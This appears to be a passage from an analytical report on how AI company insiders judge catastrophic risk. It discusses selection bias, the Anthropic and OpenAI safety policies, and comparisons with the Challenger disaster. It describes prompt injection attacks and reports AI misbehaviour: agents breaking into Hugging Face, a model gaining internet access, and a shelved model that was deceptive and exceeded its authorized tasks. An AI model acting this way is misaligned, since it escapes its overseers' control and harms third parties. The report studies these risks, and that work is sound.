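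Some of the other 96% may also have been worried but not signed because they hadn't seen the statement, distrusted the government or avoided petitions. Others may have found it too weak, as Soares did. The signers were asking only for the option to slow down, and not all of them thought disaster was likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected mostly good outcomes but thought catastrophe was likely enough to take seriously. But Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building AI smarter than people without knowing how to control it "insane and suicidal".

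The signatures are strong evidence that many insiders, including very senior ones, take the danger seriously, but weak evidence about the typical employee. More than a thousand people signed, but only a handful resigned publicly that year, so most of the worried insiders evidently stayed.

### "A less careful company would replace us"

Many of those who stay believe that leaving would make things worse. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as thinking that no one else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves". Marks said that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. Someone who accepts this argument can put the danger at 10% and still work at an AI company with a clear conscience.

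Whether it is sound depends on what would happen if the company stopped. Suppose a careful company is racing a single rival to build superintelligence, and define:

- *q*, the chance that the careful company gets there first
- *a*, the chance of catastrophe if it does
- *b*, the chance of catastrophe if the rival gets there first
- *m*, the factor by which racing each other multiplies both dangers

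If the careful company quits, the rival builds the system alone, and the danger is *b*. Staying in the race is safer only if

m × (qa + (1 − q)b) < b

Suppose the careful company has an even chance of winning the race, and that its system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 10% for the rival's. If racing doesn't make either company less careful, the overall risk is 7.5% with both in the race and 10% with the rival alone, so the careful company should stay. But if racing leads both to take less care, and this raises each system's risk by half, the overall risk with both in the race is 11.25% and the careful company should quit. Quitting is better if racing raises the risks by more than one third, or by more than one ninth if the careful company's system starts at 8% instead of 5%.

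The argument is therefore strongest for a company that is much safer than its rivals and adds little to the pressure on them. If there are many other competitors, one company's exit might hardly slow the race, which favors staying. A leading company can also use its influence to promote safety laws or show that a precaution is affordable. But a company that keeps releasing better models gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and its staff may not notice how much of the race they are causing.

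An engineer who stays at an AI company because "someone else would do my job" may be right, but then staying achieves little either. If the engineer is hard to replace, quitting would slow the company down. The argument works better for someone whose successor would be equally skilled but less cautious, such as a safety researcher who can delay the release of a dangerous model.

Employees of rival AI companies can't all be right that theirs is the most careful, but the argument for staying requires only that their company be more careful than whichever one would take its place. Suppose three companies' systems have a 4%, 8% and 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if one company quits, the other two are equally likely to replace it. The safest company's replacement would carry an average risk of 10%, so its staff are right to stay. The middle company's would average 8%, the same as its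 own. The most dangerous company's would average 6%, so its staff would make the world safer by quitting. They could still be right to stay if a newcomer more reckless than all three were waiting to enter, but employees of any company could imagine such a newcomer.

People can overrate their own employer without wanting to deceive themselves. Like the chemist choosing among plants at the start of this report, a worried researcher who picks the company that seems most careful should expect it to be somewhat less careful than it looked.

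People who sincerely make this argument should also support limits that apply to every company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that increasingly agree a slowdown may be necessary but believe none can do so alone. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* is consistent with that belief, though people gave up little by signing. Asking them to say in advance what would make them leave is a harder test. Rotblat, for example, left Los Alamos once his reason for joining was gone.

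### What employees' shares change

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after it sold them at $83 each. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026) reports that employees held about $232 billion at that price, an average of roughly $44 million each. The typical employee probably has much less, because at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more and most of the staff joined recently. If the total includes the seven cofounders, who have about $19.9 billion each, the average for everyone else is about $17.5 million.

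Holdings this large give employees a motive to believe that staying is right, and the replacement argument gives them the kind of plausible justification that Kunda described. That argument may still be correct. Employees who care deeply about Anthropic's mission might also overestimate how careful the company is, even if they owned no shares.

Giving the money away would only partly remove the motive. Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, although the company describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable in its IPO filing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). But someone who plans to spend a fortune on fighting poverty still wants the share price to rise, and may feel better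 about wanting this because the money will go to charity.

Employees' opinions also have some effect on who controls Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic and can elect most of its board. The filing also describes a class of shares that lets employees vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, people with a large financial stake could overrule people with none, and who joins or leaves the company would affect how its employees vote.

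AI employees' shares are weak evidence of what they think about extinction. Mortgage bankers' homes were much better evidence of whether they expected a crash, because a banker who expected one could sell a house and keep the cash. Selling shares protects no one from extinction. An employee who puts the chance of extinction at 20% and one who puts it at zero might hold the same shares, because the shares matter to their owner only if people survive.

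The rules on selling stock offer a better test of whether money has been keeping worried people at Anthropic or keeping them quiet. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after Anthropic announces its 2026 earnings. Pollard writes that many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. If money has been having this effect, resignations and public warnings should increase once employees have sold. Some people will also leave because they are rich, so researchers would need to ask the same employees for anonymous estimates of the danger before and after they sell. Higher estimates without any new information about AI would point to motivated reasoning, while unchanged estimates with franker public statements would point to strategic understatement.

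## Whether AI companies are coming to accept warning signs

A company can relax its safety rules while some of its employees stay worried, as the booster engineers did before the Challenger accident. This section therefore focuses on the insiders who set and apply those rules at AI companies, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI. Critics have begun to accuse such companies of normalization of deviance.

In Vaughan's account of the shuttle's seals, NASA had an earlier standard, someone recorded a departure from it, officials formally accepted the departure, and they then judged the next case by the level they had accepted. Her account suggests testing whether AI companies are coming to accept warning signs by asking whether the same four things have happened there.

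### Systems that obey hidden instructions

An AI model processes its user's instructions and outside material, such as a web page, as the same kind of text, so it may follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in the material. This weakness, called prompt injection, matters more when companies let a model take actions such as sending messages or changing files without approval.

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that the industry was normalizing the danger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his argument that companies let models take important actions based on text that nobody has checked. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, he argues, and people lower their guard or stop supervising the system because "it worked last time". The Rogers Commission used almost the same words about Challenger.

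An earlier standard did exist, since programmers have long tried to keep strangers' text from triggering important actions, but it was a habit of the profession more than a written rule at each AI company. The companies also know about the weakness. daily.dev's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a summary of Rehberger's essay, lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those that acknowledge it. Evidence on the other two questions is thinner because AI companies rarely publish the decisions that let a product act without a person's approval, whereas NASA's reviews left minutes and waivers.

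According to the same summary, competition pushes companies to release these systems anyway. If so, some of them may be knowingly taking a gamble rather than normalizing the danger. Vaughan at first thought NASA's managers had gambled this way too.

Relaxing the rules can also be reasonable. If a new model follows one hidden instruction in 1,000 and the old one followed one in ten, its maker has a good reason to let it do more alone. Researchers could check whether looser rules are justified in this way by tracking, for each new version, what it may do without approval and how well it resists attacks in tests. Rehberger's charge would be much stronger if newer versions were allowed to do more without being any better at resisting attacks.

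Rehberger's central point, that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security, holds even if the record is long. If an assistant has read a million documents without causing harm, but only 1 in 100,000 contained a hidden instruction, it has faced just ten attacks. By the method used earlier for Challenger's 24 safe flights, ten failed attacks are compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to a 26% chance that the next one succeeds. At that rate, if attackers later hide instructions in 1 document in 1,000, the next million documents could include about 260 successful attacks. A good record is a poorer guide to the future here than it was at NASA, because attackers try harder when an assistant controls more, whereas the value of the shuttle's cargo did not affect how often foam fell off.

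### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic's safety policy is easier to test because both the old and the new rules are public. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as giving people with basic scientific training significant help in making biological weapons, and the safeguards each required. An earlier version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, stated that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

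Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Situation | Old policy (May 2025) | New policy (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Use equally strong interim measures, or withdraw the model; pause training of comparable models until security is adequate | No general promise to pause |
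| A rival reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but would admit the overall risk and press the government to act | The strongest safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | No separate rule | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
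| Every rival with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | No separate rule | Delay as needed until Anthropic at least matches them |
| AI could dramatically speed up AI progress | Security against theft by state-level attackers required | Security at about that level recommended to the industry |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that the new policy weakens only the company's commitment to stronger safeguards in the future. The policy also requires a risk report every three to six months, which must cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

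Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, it might be unable to meet the most demanding requirements alone, and it cited a report by the research organization RAND that described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

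These reasons rest on the replacement argument that many AI employees make for staying in their jobs. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

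### A policy can be wrong without being drift

Anthropic replaced an earlier standard with a looser policy, which is now the baseline. But it changed the rule before any acknowledged breach. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and careless rivals overtake it, had not yet arisen. The case has no equivalent of the space shuttle's charred O-rings, which were a recorded departure from the standard that officials first excused and then came to expect.

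Anthropic's reasoning also differed from NASA's. It argued that the danger was real but that stopping alone would not reduce it, whereas NASA's reviewers had cited a run of safe results. This argument suggests that Anthropic was still aware of the danger.

The decision may still have been a mistake. Williams and Freund think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny. A pause would also have been a convincing warning to governments, and other companies may now weaken their own rules. But Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to be honest about that than to keep a promise it would not follow.

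Anthropic reportedly also argued that its old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing those consequences could make its reports more candid. NASA's booster project had a similar reason not to call seal damage an anomaly.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The old policy's exception for careless rivals weakens that charge, but the exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic let people keep thinking the promise was binding. This complaint is about honesty, whereas normalization is a failure of judgment, and a company could be guilty of either without the other.

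A more serious weakness is that the new promises to delay apply only when Anthropic is clearly ahead or when all its relevant rivals are demonstrably careful. They don't apply in a close race with one careless rival, when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to go ahead. The argument about rivals also doesn't include a level of danger at which Anthropic should stop.

### Smaller revisions

Vaughan's theory fits a series of small changes better than one large one, and Anthropic had made several small changes before 2026. Its own list of revisions shows that in October 2024 it decided that an AI's ability to copy itself and operate independently would prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. It also lengthened the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six, and replaced a fixed safety margin in its testing with a more general requirement.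 In May 2025, the same month it put its next level of security into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level had to stop.

The exception for rivals also expanded. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version allowed it if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. By 2026, concern about rivals was the main reason for rewriting the policy.

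Anthropic explained these changes publicly. It said, for instance, that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests. But giving written reasons does not rule out normalization, because NASA also wrote down its reasons for accepting erosion. NASA did not compare its latest standard with the original one. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it assessed its policy against the aims of 2023, and outsiders can make the same comparison using the published versions. Some revisions also made the policy stricter, such as one in 2024 that added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

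Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds for AI research. The lower one applied once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and it required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped this threshold and the commitment to provide that explanation. It kept the higher threshold, which applies once a model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

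Anthropic has since issued three more versions, all between April 2 and May 26, 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further update to the threshold for automating AI research. An update can make a threshold stricter or clearer as well as looser. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. Vaughan's theory predicts that drift would begin with a vague threshold that a company keeps revising and may already have crossed.

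### When OpenAI stopped

A company that had normalized danger would explain away warning signs and carry on, but OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to a security incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cyberattack capabilities in OpenAI's safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. Many computing jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

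OpenAI also has a new procedure for alerts about a model's behavior, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they must pause the training run or test. The people who want to continue therefore have to show that the alarm is mistaken, which reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before Challenger's launch.

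The second pause in training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes tighter rules since then, including one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

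Both pauses followed incidents that were hard to ignore. NASA also grounded the shuttle for obvious problems while accepting vaguer ones. So the pauses show that OpenAI reacts to obvious warnings, but they are weaker evidence about how it treats vague ones.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative, because the warning came from tests and not from a public accident. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI gave up a planned release rather than accept a departure from its own standards.

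OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI kept to its standard if the successor passed the same tests that the shelved model failed. But if it adjusted the tests in between, the episode would look more like NASA's changing definition of a failed engine. OpenAI could settle this by publishing both models' results on the same tests.

The new rules could also weaken with use, like the launch constraint that Marshall kept waiving. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues, but treats a full safety case, a rigorous argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as an aspiration. Outsiders could judge OpenAI's rules better if the company reported how many alerts led to a pause and how often someone granted an exception. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI's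 unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be a candid warning, but people could also come to expect such misalignment, as they came to expect "some O-ring erosion".

The pauses are also relevant to Anthropic's case for dropping its promise. OpenAI paused alone twice and still released a leading model that autumn, so a short pause doesn't necessarily make a company uncompetitive. But a pause until someone solves a hard safety problem could last years. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its pauses hurt it competitively and has proposed rules that would bind every developer.

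### A clean record and working safeguards

Axios reports that Anthropic responded to OpenAI's August announcement by arguing that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause. An absence of disasters cannot establish this, because it could also mean that the models did not try to do serious harm or were unable to.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined for METR Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods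 would detect a higher risk.

The reason matters because capabilities are the part that changes fastest. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is

P = t × c × f

where *t* is the chance that a model tries to cause serious harm, *c* is the chance that it is capable of succeeding if nothing stops it, and *f* is the chance that the safeguards fail. If these are 10%, 1% and 50%, the overall chance is 0.05%, and the company will very probably have a clean record. If the next model's capability rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the chance becomes 2.5%, or 50 times higher. Managers who credited the clean record to their safeguards would not see the increase coming.

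Anthropic's report gives four arguments that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. One is that experience with earlier models suggests so, and the other three concern training methods and direct tests. The report also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. An outside review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), also cited experience with previous models, along with their limited capabilities, in agreeing that the risk was low.

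Jurkovic and colleagues described METR's October review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but the reviewers say that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

The August report also described a safeguard that failed without an obvious disaster. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter, and revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risks upward. Before the discovery, those months would have counted as evidence that the safeguards worked.

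In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A company in denial would be unlikely to do this, and NASA's managers did the reverse when they described repeated damage as familiar. But Anthropic also continued its work at the higher rating. Its policy requires it to explain whether the benefits justify the risk, but sets no rating at which it must stop. If a later report rates the risk "moderate" and the work goes on, readers will not be able to tell whether Anthropic has exceeded its limit for acceptable risk or raised it. Anthropic could prevent this by stating the limit now, before hindsight can influence the choice.

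## How to correct an insider's risk estimate

A regulator often has to judge how dangerous a technology is from estimates by the people who run it. Most of this section uses the invented enterprise from the start of this report, where selection produced a staff whose median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was 0.21%. The regulator suspects that worried people stayed away and wants to know what everyone qualified for the work would have said.

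### From the insiders back to the pool

To work backward, the regulator needs to know which part of the qualified pool joined and how widely estimates varied in it. If estimates follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, then

pool's median = insiders' median × 10^(z × s)

Here *z* is how many standard deviations the insiders' median is below the pool's, and *s* is the size of one standard deviation in powers of ten. If the less worried half joined, *z* is 0.674. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, *s* is 1, and the pool's median is 0.21% × 10^0.674, or about 1%. If estimates vary half as widely, *s* is 0.5 and the pool's median is 0.46%.

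The same survey result is compatible with very different pools:

| Who joined | One standard deviation in the pool | Pool's median |
|---|---|---|
| The less worried quarter | Factor of 10 | 3% |
| The less worried half | Factor of 10 | 1% |
| People whose estimate fell below their own limit | Factor of 10 | 0.74% |
| The less worried half | Factor of 3.2 | 0.46% |
| People sorted only by risk tolerance | Any | 0.21% |
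| The more worried half | Factor of 10 | 0.044% |

The last row could describe an institute that people join because they fear the technology. Its staff's estimate needs lowering by as much as the estimate in the second row needs raising. If people chose where to work based only on how much they mind danger, rather than on how likely they think it is, any correction would introduce an error.

You can't reliably tell which row applies from the insiders' answers alone. If a pool had a median estimate of 1% and its less worried half joined the enterprise, the middle half of these insiders would give estimates between 0.07% and 0.48%. A random sample from a less divided pool with a median of 0.21% could give nearly the same range, 0.08% to 0.55%, and would need no correction. The two cases differ mainly in the highest estimates, since about 14% of the random sample would put the risk above 1%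 and none of the selected group would. But real people don't sort themselves so neatly, so a few high estimates would not rule out selection.

### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed a more general way to handle this problem and applied it to women's work in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979). Researchers could observe wages only for women who had jobs, and the wage a woman could expect affected whether she took one.

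When the model is applied to risk estimates, one part predicts how dangerous a person thinks the enterprise is from facts such as age and training, and the other predicts how inclined that person is to join. Both parts leave out influences such as temperament or a conversation with a frightened colleague. If the influences that make people more eager to join than predicted also tend to make them less worried than predicted, insiders will give lower estimates than outsiders with the same age and training.

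The size of the difference depends on how strongly these two leftovers are correlated, how widely estimates vary, and how few people join. A perfect negative correlation means that people joined only because they thought the danger was small. A correlation of zero means that beliefs played no part beyond what age and training predict, and a positive one means that more worried people were more likely to join. For people who joined because their estimate fell below their own limit, the correlation is about −0.7. By adjusting this one number, Heckman's model can therefore cover most of the table's rows and the cases between them.

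Researchers estimate that number in two steps. They first compare people who joined with people who did not, to calculate how likely someone with a given background was to join. They then check whether insiders whose backgrounds made joining unlikely give lower risk estimates than their age and training would predict. These insiders probably needed an unusual reason to join, such as an unusually low estimate of the danger, while people whose backgrounds made joining nearly certain did not.

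A survey of insiders can't be used for the first step, because it includes nobody who stayed away. According to *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992), the method also usually requires something that affects whether people join but not what they believe. Living near the employer makes a job easier to accept, but it may not qualify, because someone who lives near several AI companies probably also hears more about AI, which could change their estimate of its dangers.

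The assumption of a normal curve matters too. Winship and Mare report that wrongly assuming a normal curve when estimating an average from an incomplete sample causes minimal error if the sample includes three quarters of the pool. If it includes only half, the error is substantial when researchers know nothing about the missing people, but not when they know who is missing and that their values lie beyond a certain limit. A list of the 500 people who stayed away because they put the risk above 1% would therefore make the regulator's correction much more reliable, even if it didn't include their exact estimates.

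Winship and Mare conclude that Heckman's method for correcting selection bias is "no panacea". Researchers have checked related methods against experiments that randomly assigned people to job training. The corrected estimates came closer to the experimental results than ordinary statistical estimates did, but they often still differed substantially from them and changed with the choice of variables.

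Another approach is to calculate the widest range that the missing data allow. Suppose half the people who could have joined an enterprise did, and 10% of those insiders put the risk above 1%. The share of the whole pool who put it above 1% must then be between 5%, if nobody who stayed away agrees, and 55%, if all of them do. The range is wide, but it doesn't depend on assumptions about how risk estimates are distributed.

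Selection can also hide a relationship between two things. Winship and Mare describe studies within American colleges in which scores on the SAT, an admissions test, barely predicted who would graduate. When researchers also modeled who applied, got in and enrolled, the scores strongly predicted graduation. Similarly, if people who know a lot about AI's dangers and are worried by them refuse to work at AI companies, a survey inside the companies might show no link between knowledge and worry, even if one exists in the wider pool of potential employees.

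### The pool can be wrong too

By recovering the pool's median of 1%, the regulator learns what qualified people believe, but they may be wrong. The correction makes the estimate more accurate if people's estimates differ mainly by chance error, as in the example of the chemist who picks the plant that looks safest. But if the calm half of the pool was calm because it had better evidence, the correction may make the estimate less accurate.

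What insiders learn after joining further complicates the correction. Suppose they learn something on the job that would justify anyone halving their estimate. Their median when they joined was therefore 0.42%, and the pool's was 2%. The backward calculation still gives 1%, which is what the whole pool would believe if everyone in it knew what the insiders know. That is a better figure than the 2% that a poll of the whole pool would have produced before anyone joined. But if the insiders halved their estimates through wishful thinking, the survey result would be the same, and the regulator should undo the halving as well and use 2%.

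The regulator also has to decide who counts as qualified. Field found that a third of the AI experts surveyed had either never heard of the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or had only heard of it. The safety researchers knew more about ideas like this but slightly less about some ordinary machine-learning methods. A pool drawn from only one of these groups would therefore lack some relevant knowledge.

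People outside the enterprise can have motives of their own. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* is a post by someone who had considered a career in AI safety and later became skeptical. The writer blamed most of their earlier belief on self-aggrandizing motivated reasoning, misleading language, and numbers that others had suggested without good grounds. This is one person's account, and the new belief could have flattering causes too. But it illustrates why a regulator shouldn't simply replace the insiders' median risk estimate with their critics'.

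### Counting the same gap twice

Selection, attrition, motivated reasoning and normalization can each explain why insiders worry less, so correcting for each one separately can count the same gap more than once. Suppose the insiders' median estimate is 0.21% and the pool's is 1%, a gap of a factor of 4.7. An analyst attributes the whole gap to selection and multiplies the insiders' median by 4.7, then doubles the result for motivated reasoning and doubles it again for normalization. The final estimate is about 4%, four times the pool's median, although the correction for selection had already closed the gap.

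The factors have to multiply to the gap the analyst observed. If records show that recruits' median estimate was 0.42% on their first day, selection accounts for a factor of about 2.4 and everything afterward for a factor of 2. The factors could be larger if something else raised the insiders' estimates, such as knowledge of accidents the enterprise never publicized, but the analyst would then need evidence for each factor beyond the gap itself.

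Correcting separately for attrition and motivated reasoning can also count the same people twice. Suppose 20 of 100 employees are worried, and 10 of them resign while the other 10 persuade themselves that the danger is small. An analyst who corrects for 20 resignations and 20 changes of mind would add back 40 worried employees when there were only 20.

The same mistake can happen when estimates pass from one office to another. A consultant raises the staff's estimate from 0.21% to 1% to allow for selection and reports only the result. A ministry official who knows the figure originally came from insiders then raises it by the same factor, to 4.7%. To prevent this, the consultant should report the original figure and each adjustment.

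### Explaining a belief does not refute it

An engineer might object that these biases don't show whether the machine is safe. Engineers may call a reactor safe because only people who trust reactors apply for the job, but the reactor could still be safe. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

Sometimes what causes a person to hold a belief is also a good reason to hold it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of someone who believes a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby is called Owen. Similarly, an engineer may trust a valve because she has inspected it for ten years.

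In the harder cases, the cause of a belief has no bearing on whether the belief is true. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between kinds of truth, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He accepted it, and was disturbed that he might have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

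The philosopher Ronald Dworkin responds that a person with good reasons for a belief can count it as lucky that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova rejects this with a thought experiment. You read some data and conclude that pet therapy helps sick elderly people. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to make half the participants misread the data, but won't say which half. You can't reasonably reply that pet therapy does work and so you must have been in the unaffected half, because that reply relies on the judgment now in doubt.

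Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken, and that this reason must not depend on the belief or the arguments for it. An engineer therefore can't answer a charge of bias by repeating the safety calculation that the bias may have affected. Better answers would be an outside check of the calculation or evidence that engineers hired the same way had judged earlier dangers correctly.

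On this view, it also matters whether people in one position have better evidence than people in another. Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, so he had no independent reason to trust the Oxford view more. Engineers, however, usually have some reason to think that working on a reactor teaches people about reactors. Learning that they are self-selected should therefore reduce their confidence less than Cohen's discovery should have reduced his, unless the selection was very strong.

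White argued that such discoveries are worrying only because they reveal disagreement among capable people. Vavova replied that if a dictator brainwashed everyone into the same belief, the lack of dissent would not make it more reliable. Similarly, most homeowners before the 2008 crash shared mortgage bankers' expectation that house prices would keep rising, so their agreement should have given the bankers little reassurance.

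Philosophers also disagree about what to do when the evidence of bias is weak. Silva (2018) argues in *Etiological information and diminishing justification* that merely learning where a belief came from can reduce a person's justification for it. Yarandi describes "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, where such a discovery is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief, though it can still give the person a reason to address the worry. An engineer in this position might keep the estimate of 0.21% but ask a colleague at another company to check it.

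Vavova adds that people generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it affected them. The regulator doesn't know whether or how bias affected the insiders' figure of 0.21%, so the right correction could be upward, downward or zero. A general suspicion of bias is a reason to trust the figure less, but it doesn't justify replacing it with any particular higher one.

### Testimony and argument

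An insider's bias matters less when others can check the reasoning behind the estimate. If an engineer only states that the risk is 0.21%, the regulator has to guess what evidence supports the number, and that guess depends on the engineer's expertise and possible bias. The engineer's motives hardly matter if the regulator has the complete calculation and can check every step.

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that an expert's opinion is a sign that good arguments exist, but adds little for someone who has fully understood those arguments. He gives the example of a sprinkler that runs only at night. Knowing that it is night makes it more likely that the sidewalk is slippery, but once you know the sprinkler is running, knowing the time doesn't change that likelihood.

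In practice, the regulator still has to rely partly on the insider. Yudkowsky acknowledges that experts are more likely to know of evidence against a claim, and that their judgment of a difficult step may rest on decades of experience. One reader replied that people who seem to give a full technical case often present only a small part of what convinced them. Biased insiders might also leave out a test that went badly, and checking the steps they included would not reveal the omission. The regulator therefore needs access to the enterprise's records as well as its arguments.

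Testimony can be misleading even if every witness is unbiased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that a juror may discount an expert because a lawyer went looking for one who would help the case. The lawyer might, for example, ask ten engineers about a collapsed bridge and call the only one who thought it had been sound. That engineer may be sincere, but the juror would be wrong to treat the opinion as typical.

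Ballantyne argues that to discount someone's judgment for personal bias, we need reason to think that a particular factor biases such judgments and that it applies to this person. We should also know of nothing that counteracts it. A father's praise for his son's performance at a music contest is normally weak evidence, but it might deserve more weight if the father were a professional judge trained to avoid favoritism. By this standard, an engineer's salary is a reason to suspect bias, but a long record of reporting faults at the employer's expense could outweigh it.

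The regulator should apply the same test to critics and to its own judgment. Psychologists have found that people see bias in others much more readily than in themselves, partly because they look for their own bias by introspection, which rarely detects it. Ballantyne compares this to flying a small aircraft at high altitude, where a lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's reasoning while it still feels sound. The pilot needs an oxygen detector, and people who judge risks similarly need a check other than their own sense of being fair.

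### Ways to get better evidence

Each of these methods could supply something that an ordinary survey of insiders lacks:

| Method | What it can add | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask people who left or refused to join | The views missing from a staff survey | Finding them, and freeing them to speak | They may want to justify their decision |
| Ask insiders anonymously | Estimates they would not give in public | Less precise results | Insiders may sincerely believe a biased estimate |
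| Record estimates before people join | A baseline for later changes | Years of waiting and a large sample | The worried may drop out of the study |
| Examine private conduct | Beliefs people have acted on | Loss of privacy | The conduct may not depend on the danger |
| Fix limits before seeing results | A record of when standards change | Stopping for false alarms | Managers may waive or rewrite the limits |

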